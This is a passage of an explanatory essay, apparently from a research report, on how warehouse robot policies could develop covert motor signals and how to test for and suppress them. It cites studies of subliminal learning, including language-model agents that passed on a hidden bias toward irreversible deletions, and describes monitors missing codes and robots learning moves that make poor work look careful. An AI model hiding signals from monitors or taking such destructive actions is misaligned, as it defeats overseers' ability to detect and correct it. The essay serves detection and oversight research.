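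A robot can also leave information for itself. Suppose A's policy reacts only to current sensor readings, and A looks into the aisle at the start of a trip but doesn't choose its route until a minute later. A could use its posture as memory by raising its lifting fork slightly after seeing a pallet, then taking the detour whenever its sensors detect a raised fork. The closest experimental evidence is the coded symbols that a language model wrote for itself in Skaf and colleagues' coin-flipping experiment.

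In some ways, such a habit should be easier to learn than a code between two robots, because all the benefit counts towards A's own score and one policy does both the writing and the reading. A still has to learn both to write the signal and to read it, and the reward has to cover a period long enough to include both raising the fork and choosing a route.

A can also measure its own position more precisely than anyone else can. If the fork can move ten centimetres and A's joint sensor can reliably distinguish positions one millimetre apart, the sensor can read about 100 positions, or 6.6 bits. A camera that can distinguish only five-millimetre steps could read about 20, or 4.3 bits. If training penalised a visibly raised fork, A could signal with differences too small for the camera to detect.

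Objects can serve the same purpose. Shao mentions both changing posture and moving nearby objects as ways to put information into an environment. Robot A could nudge an empty crate on its way past the aisle and look at the crate on its way back. The crate stays in place while A does other work, but other robots can also read the message, and anyone who moves the crate while tidying up erases it.

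An engineer could make the improvised channel unnecessary by giving the policy a memory, such as a stored record of recent images, just as a radio link would make it unnecessary between two robots. A policy that had already learned to use the channel might still keep using it.

### A later model trained on the recordings

Recordings of A may also be used to train a later model. Experiments with language models suggest that data produced by one model can pass its habits to another, even when nobody can find those habits by reading the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and asked to continue lists of three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and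 train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instructions, but in some cases it names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

The leading explanation depends on the two models starting out the same. Suppose both begin with the same parameters and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how slight changes in the parameters alter the model's outputs, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If η is the size of one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, the student's parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's own change is

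Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. A student that learns to continue number lists the way a cat-loving teacher does can therefore pick up some of the teacher's preference for cats. The guarantee doesn't apply if the student and teacher start with different parameters.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point greatly helps a teacher model pass a bias to its student, but isn't necessary. They compared students of biased teachers with control students of unbiased ones. When teacher and student came from the same small language model, 97% of the students preferred the animal their teacher was biased toward more strongly than any control did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models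 started with different parameters and saw their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of 0.8 points among those students.

Some of the hidden information was in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. If robot data behaved similarly, a later model might pick up a habit from how often A leaned by various amounts, even if the order of the movements carried no information.

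Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student, a method called LoRA, but not when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. Tang and colleagues did find it when they adjusted every parameter of a smaller model, so the effect does not require LoRA. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect also depended heavily on context. In one case, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions.

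Subliminal learning can also transmit more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Other students trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that take images as input, using pictures of geometric shapes and answers made up of numbers. This setting is closer to robotics because some robot policies build on such models.

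The most relevant test, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026), used records of actions. The researchers trained a language-model agent to delete files and accounts when it had milder options, then had it produce plans for harmless tasks such as writing reports. They discarded any plan that mentioned deletion or something similar and trained student models on the rest. In a simulated environment where the agents' commands took effect, 33.9% of the students' episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed. The rate was 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

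Inspecting the records did little to stop this. A second language model looked for any hint of deletion and removed only one plan in 1,200, and the students' bias did not fall. The biased teacher's surviving plans were milder than the comparison teacher's, so the visible actions alone should have made a student more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not work out what carried the bias. The filter itself may have left a trace, since it removed many more plans for some tasks than for others.

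The results varied a lot between training runs. In a simpler test where the agent only had to state its plan, students of three separately trained teachers chose destruction in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. A teacher trained to destroy things only after a trigger phrase did not pass on that rule at all. The agent's actions were typed commands, so the experiment doesn't show what a later model would learn from recorded wheel speeds.

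Even if a later robot picked up A's habits this way, A would not have been signalling to it. The teachers in these experiments gained nothing when a student acquired their habits, so the students were learning only from a cue. That could conceivably change if a company repeatedly trained new policies on its fleet's recordings and kept only the model lineages that performed best. Habits that helped successors would then tend to persist, but feedback over whole generations of models would be slow and noisy.

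A keyed message might not survive copying. Chang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a copy of their robot's policy would lose the message because it would draw fresh random noise at each step, and the message depends on the order of the noise over time. A later model could therefore inherit a general tendency from the recordings but not a code of this kind.

### People outside the fleet

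Chang and colleagues imagine regulators, auditors and bystanders reading their messages. A driverless car could show which fleet protocol it is running, or a robot could identify its operator to anyone who had the key and a video. Engineers would have to build in these messages, because a regulator who only reads and records them does not change the robot's reward.

Training would reward A for signalling to a person only if that person's response affected the score, as with a remote operator who frees stuck robots or a reviewer who rates recordings of deliveries. A might then learn movements that bring help sooner or earn better ratings, including ones that make poor work look careful. The person would be responding to the signal, perhaps without realising it. A competitor who obtained the footage would not affect training, so anything they learned from A's movements would come from cues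 or from signals meant for someone else.

### What robots learn from, and where a verdict could enter

Many robots learn at least partly by imitation, which changes the pressures on them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that trial and error can be expensive or unsafe on a real machine, so it is sometimes easier for an expert to demonstrate the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the basic method, behaviour cloning. It adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions more probable, by minimising

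−Σ log π(demonstrated action | what the robot has observed, its task)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The sum contains nothing about a receiver's response or an outsider's suspicion, so cloning gives a robot no reason to invent a signal or to hide one.

But cloning can copy a signal that already exists. Suppose the recordings come from an older robot that always went left when the aisle was blocked and right when it was clear. If blocked and clear aisles are equally common, a new policy that ignored the aisle would give each recorded side a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per pass. A policy that reproduced this code would avoid that loss. The new robot would therefore learn the code even if no other robot still responded to it.

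Robots can learn by trial and error in simulation without the danger to real machines, and a shared reward there can favour signals in the ways already described. A company might then fine-tune the policy on recordings from working robots, as the contracts Stapp describes anticipate. It is unclear whether any company also lets inspection verdicts influence this training.

The most direct way would be to subtract points when an inspector flags a movement. Filtering the training data is easier to overlook because it looks like ordinary cleaning. Suppose engineers remove from the fleet's recordings any trips that inspection software flags, then train each new policy to imitate the rest. At first, A uses the obvious pillar code on a third of trips, a slight lean on another third, and no signal on the rest. The software flags 90% of trips with the pillar code, 10% of those with the lean and none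 of the others. Of the remaining trips, 5% use the pillar code, 45% use the lean and 50% have no signal. If each new policy copies the proportions in its filtered data, repeating the process gradually removes both codes.

The outcome changes if engineers also prefer recordings of efficient work. Suppose they keep 80% of the unflagged trips on which a signal helped B, but only 60% of those without a signal. Each round then multiplies the relative share of the pillar code by 0.08, the lean by 0.72 and trips without a signal by 0.6. After five rounds, A leans on 71% of trips, and the pillar code has practically disappeared. The inspector's verdicts removed the easily seen pillar code, and the preference for efficient trips made the less visible lean more common, even though nobody rewarded A for hiding anything. If the software had flagged more than a quarter of the leaning trips, trips without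 a signal would have become the most common instead.

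## How to test whether a movement carries a hidden signal

Finding information in a robot's movement is weak evidence of signalling, because any purposeful movement reveals something about its purpose. If A could be heading for any of eight loading bays, someone who sees which one it enters learns three bits, three times what the pillar code conveys, yet A would drive the same way if the warehouse were empty. A test for signalling therefore has to include the receiver's behaviour, and to show that the signal is hidden, it also has to compare the receiver with an outsider.

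### Why correlation is not enough

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Despite the name, a cue is enough to meet this definition. An agent shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

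Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which both agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. The payoffs changed at random every round. The agents' messages came to predict their own next actions, as if they were announcing their plans. The researchers then trained new pairs, but replaced each message with a random one before the other agent received it. The receiver could no longer learn anything from the messages, yet the ones the agents originally sent still predicted the senders' actions. In the largest games, the measure of how strongly messages and actions were related was 0.54 when the real messages were delivered and 0.60 when they were replaced.

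This happened because each agent's network computed its message and its action from the same internal features, so features that distinguished one action from another also affected the message. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two outputs separate networks, the measure fell to 0.02. Robot A could pick up a pillar habit in the same way if it steers using the features that help it recognise a fallen pallet, even if no other robot responds.

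Correlating A's movement with B's response can also mislead. Suppose B makes deliveries on half its trips and clears fallen pallets on the other half. After A goes left, B avoids the aisle if it is delivering and enters it if it is clearing pallets. Across both jobs, the side A takes is uncorrelated with B's route, even though B follows A's signal on every trip. Lowe and colleagues describe this weakness in a measure called instantaneous coordination, which Grupen and colleagues later used on their pursuers.

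The pursuers show the opposite error. Even in the team whose members ignored one another and ran straight at the evader, the measured influence rose slightly as the pursuers got slower. Grupen and colleagues call this phantom coordination. At 40% of the evader's speed, the three pursuers sometimes formed a triangle by accident, in one case for 60 steps while the evader zigzagged inside it. They were all reacting to the same evader, so one pursuer's turns could help predict another's.

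### Changing what the receiver sees

Experimenters can rule out such coincidences by changing only the signal. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports an example from a game played with symbols. Across 600,000 decisions, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message and 50.3% of the time with a shuffled one. With no message, it was right half the time.

The change must affect only what the receiver sees of the sender. If someone physically moved one pursuer, the evader would react, and the other pursuers would then react to the evader. Editing one pursuer's view of its teammate avoids this.

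It is better to replace the sender's signal with a real one from another occasion than to blank it out. As with the food-seeking robots' pulses, the missing input may itself disrupt the receiver. Lowe and colleagues also recommend against blanking.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) show why both comparisons are worth making. They studied language models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, messages raised one model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but 8.1 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. Most of the gain therefore came from having a message, whatever it was about. On easier problems, a smaller model scored one point lower with messages than without. Messages from a different problem lowered its accuracy by 6.2 points, and messages from the right problem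 recovered 5.2 of those points, so the content helped even though messages slightly lowered accuracy overall.

Another test changes what the sender knows. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes swapping a fact that only one agent has, without changing the other agent's context, to see whether the final answer follows the swapped fact. This test is especially useful for movement because the experimenter does not have to know which feature of the movement carries the message. In the warehouse, the experimenter would show A's camera a fallen pallet that isn't there and record which route B takes.

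### Comparing a partner with an outsider

These interventions can establish that B uses A's movement, but not that anyone else would fail to read it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a measure called the steganographic gap. It compares how much a signal helps the receiver with a task and how much it helps an outsider of similar ability:

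gap = (receiver's score with the signal − without it) − (outsider's score with the signal − without it)

B could read the slight lean fairly well, but the ceiling camera mostly missed it. If the aisle is blocked on half of all trips, B and an outsider using the camera each start with a 50% chance of guessing its state correctly. Watching the movement raises that chance to 90% for B and 55% for the outsider. The gains are 40 and 5 percentage points, a gap of 35 points. Dividing the gap by B's gain gives 0.875, the share of the benefit that the outsider misses.

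Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on language models they had trained to track a coin using codewords. The normalised gap between a model with a large set of codewords and a second model with none was about 0.92. It was 0.29 when the second model had some of the codewords, and about zero when both models were the same.

When anyone can read a code, trained and untrained readers do equally well. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to predict the decision. Both this model and an untrained one could use the tone to predict the decision correctly about 88% of the time. Similarly, an outsider who knows how to drive could probably interpret a car backing up to let another driver go first about as well as a trained model could.

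The result depends on what the inspector asks and how capable the outsider is. An inspector who asks both sides about the aisle will find no gap if A is signalling its battery level instead. A less capable outsider can also create a gap where nothing is hidden, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several outsiders of different abilities. The gap shrank when they gave an outsider more time to reason about the coded text.

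The steganographic gap measures what each side can extract when asked. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï instead measures what each does in the ordinary course of its task. The experimenter rewords a message but keeps its meaning. If the wording carries a code, the partner's behaviour should change, and an outsider's should not:

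partner-outsider listening = (change in the partner's actions) − (change in the outsider's actions)

The change in B's behavior is half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probability before and after rewording. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). If B takes the detour with probability 0.9 before rewording and 0.1 after, the change is 0.8.

Denamganaï tested this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all played by language models. In some markets, the first letter of one seller's remarks signalled to a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. The outsider was a fresh copy of the second seller's model, without the private instructions and notes. Denamganaï replayed 40 recorded decisions for each kind of market, with the original remark and with a reworded one. The measure was 0.59 with the code alone and about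 0.5 when the first seller also stated an intention in plain words, whether or not that intention agreed with the code. In the three kinds of market without a code, the measure was between −0.10 and −0.01.

A monitor given only the first seller's remarks flagged none of the 50 markets, though 20 had a code. When given every seller's remarks, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion, because ordinary sellers talked openly about minimum prices.

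The test had an easy target, because the experimenter supplied the code in the instructions and scripted the first seller's remarks. The result therefore doesn't show that the test would find a code that developed in training. The test also can't detect a code carried by a message's meaning, since rewording keeps the meaning. Similarly, a test that varies only how a robot drives would miss a signal carried by which of two errands the robot does first.

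The choice of outsider needs particular care with robots. Suppose the outsider is a robot from another training run that has learned the opposite pillar code. Showing it A on the other side of the pillar would change its route as much as B's, but in the opposite direction. Partner-outsider listening would therefore be zero, even though the outsider misreads every signal. The steganographic gap would still be large, because the outsider's guesses would get worse when it saw A. An outsider that never trained with a partner would avoid this problem.

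### A proposed experiment with the warehouse robots

In a proposed experiment, engineers would train 80 pairs of robots, 20 in each of four conditions. In every condition, the reward would count deliveries and contain no term for signalling.

| | No detection penalty | Detection penalty |
|---|---|---|
| B cannot see into the aisle | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| B has its own camera in the aisle | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |

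With its own camera, B doesn't need a signal from A. For the detection penalty, a network predicts from the ceiling footage whether the aisle is blocked, and the robots' reward is lowered when the prediction is correct. The network continues to train alongside the robots.

The habit should be much rarer with the aisle camera if it developed because B needed information, but just as common if it developed for another reason, such as keeping out of B's way. The engineers should compare the number of pairs with the habit, not the number of trips, because a thousand trips by one pair are still only one case of the habit developing. If 15 of 20 pairs developed it without the camera and 3 of 20 did with it, that would be strong evidence that B's need for information shaped the habit.

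After training, the engineers would stop all learning and begin with the pairs in which B cannot see into the aisle. If pallets block the aisle at random on half of all trips, B can be right only half the time without outside information. If B chose correctly on 60% of trips, about 100 trips would be enough to put its accuracy two standard errors above chance. Detecting the same advantage from team scores would take about 20,000 trips with the code and 20,000 without, given the 100-second variation in scores assumed earlier.

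The engineers would next test the false pallet. If B takes the detour more often when A's camera shows one, information is getting from A to B. The engineers would then repeat the test with A hidden from B. If the effect remains, B is getting the information some other way, such as from when A reaches a shared charging point.

To find the movement responsible, the engineers would replace A's pass in B's view with an equally quick and safe one from another trip. They would first use passes from trips with the same aisle state, which should leave B's choices unchanged. If B's choices do change, the editing itself is affecting them. The engineers would then use passes from trips with the opposite state. If the code is perfect, this should raise B's average loss from 10 seconds to 30, while passes chosen at random should raise it to 20.

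Swapping partners between pairs would show how widely the robots share the code. Gradually adding noise to A's movements would show how easily the code is disrupted. A signal carried by A's choice of side should survive almost any noise that still lets A drive, but one carried by a slight lean might become unreadable long before A's deliveries suffer.

Finally, the engineers would train new networks to read the state of the aisle from labelled recordings of the same robot A. Some networks would use the ceiling camera's view and others would use B's. This would give outsiders a fair chance to read A's movements, which Bullard and colleagues' observers did not have.

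| Conclusion | What the tests would show |
|---|---|
| Cue that B ignores | A's movement depends on the aisle, but replacing it does not change B's route |
| Cue that B uses | Replacing the movement changes B's route, but A's habit is just as common when B has its own camera |
| Signal | Replacing the movement changes B's route, and the habit is much rarer when B has its own camera |
| Private convention | The tests for a signal succeed, and B reads A but partners from other pairs do not |
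| Covert motor encoding | The tests for a signal succeed, and outsiders trained on labelled recordings from a specified camera still fail |

A code can be both a private convention and covert. It can also be covert from the ceiling camera but not from B's position.

If the detection penalty removes the signal, B's average loss should return to 20 seconds. If B still loses only about 10 while the monitor does no better than chance, the signal has probably changed to a form the monitor can't detect, and testing the newly trained outsiders would show whether a different monitor could find it. If equally well-hidden codes develop without the penalty, the penalty did not cause the hiding. If A moves strangely in the pairs with both an aisle camera and a penalty, it may be confusing the monitor without sending B any message.

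### False alarms and missed codes

Testing 20 features of A's movement against ten facts gives 200 comparisons, and about ten would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The inspector should therefore choose promising comparisons using one set of trips and test them again on another.

Small samples can also make identical behaviour look different. Suppose B picks its route by tossing a coin. Five choices after one view and five after another will differ by about 0.25 on average on Denamganaï's scale, even though B ignores A. If the outsider always takes the same route, its change is zero, so comparing it with B would wrongly suggest a code. Denamganaï corrects for this by sampling each agent's responses to the unchanged message twice and subtracting the difference between the two samples.

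An outsider from another pair may also deliver slowly for reasons unrelated to a code. It might brake late or misjudge A's speed even if it understood every signal. If it still delivers slowly when given a radio report of the aisle, its difficulty isn't with the code.

Slow codes, which spread a signal over many movements, are harder to catch. Suppose A passes on the left 55% of the time in weeks when part of the warehouse is closed and 45% of the time in other weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally common. One pass carries only about 0.007 bits, and replacing it would hardly affect B. But by counting the left passes among 400 in the same week, B could identify the kind of week with about 98% accuracy. To find such a code, the experimenter would have to replace whole weeks of passes and watch B for at least as long afterwards.

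The published tests share this weakness. Lowe and colleagues measured a message's effect only on the next action, Denamganaï reworded only the latest message, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses effects that appear after the test has ended. A test can also miss a code if A sends the same message in more than one way, for example by both choosing a side and pausing. Replacing only one of these signals might not change B's route because B can still use the other. The false-pallet test avoids that problem because it changes everything A does in response to the aisle.

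### Smoothing and randomising movement

Engineers can also reduce the capacity for signals without first finding one. Smoothing weakens small, fast variations. Suppose a filter between A's policy and its motors completes 63% of any change in commanded speed within one second. By the earlier formula, a wobble at one cycle per second would keep only 16% of its amplitude, and one that takes five seconds per cycle would keep 62%. The filter would also slow the robot's reactions. A robot travelling at one metre per second would roll about a metre further after a command to stop, so emergency stops would have to bypass the filter.

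Filtering A's commands helps because it weakens the signal before the floor and the camera add their noise. Smoothing the recording afterwards would shrink the signal and that noise together, so it would protect much less against a decoder like the one Chang and colleagues built, which matches patterns frequency by frequency.

Adding noise to the movement is another option, but it can take a lot of noise to limit the signal. If a signal in A's jitter has the same power as the surrounding noise, and both follow a bell curve, each independent movement can carry up to half a bit. Reducing that to 0.07 bits takes ten times as much noise power, which makes the noise in A's movement about three times as large. Noise can also ruin the task, as the crashes of Chang and colleagues' lander showed.

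Neither remedy does much to stop A from signaling through which side of the pillar it takes. A separate program could choose A's side by coin toss. If it does this on every pass, A's side conveys nothing. If it does this on only half of them, the capacity falls from one bit to 0.19 bits, but B can still save five seconds a trip, down from ten. The benefit of a signal can therefore fall much more slowly than the number of bits it carries.

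Engineers can also test for a signal by randomising A's choice of side. If the two sides really are equivalent, this shouldn't slow the fleet unless another robot was using A's choice. A slowdown would suggest that the fleet's performance depended on the choice, as performance depended on the symbols in Skaf and colleagues' coin task. But B might just have relied on A's regular habits to stay out of its way, so the engineers should check whether the lost time comes from B choosing the wrong route.

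The coin has to be tossed again for every pass. In *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, Cope and Schoots (2021) shuffled the meanings of symbols between episodes but kept them fixed within each one. A "teacher" agent first sent a symbol for each item while a "student" agent could also see the item. The teacher then used a symbol to identify an item the student couldn't see. This training, and a version that altered individual symbols at random, made agents better at communicating with strangers because they could agree on a code during the episode. If engineers swapped left and right at the pillar only once a day, A and B might learn to agree on a new code each day.

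If training continues after the change, it could also move the signal to something the engineers haven't randomised, such as a pause, so they would have to repeat the tests. If the pillar code was saving ten seconds a trip, removing it would make B's deliveries ten seconds slower on average. A radio link would recover that time, and inspectors could read its log.
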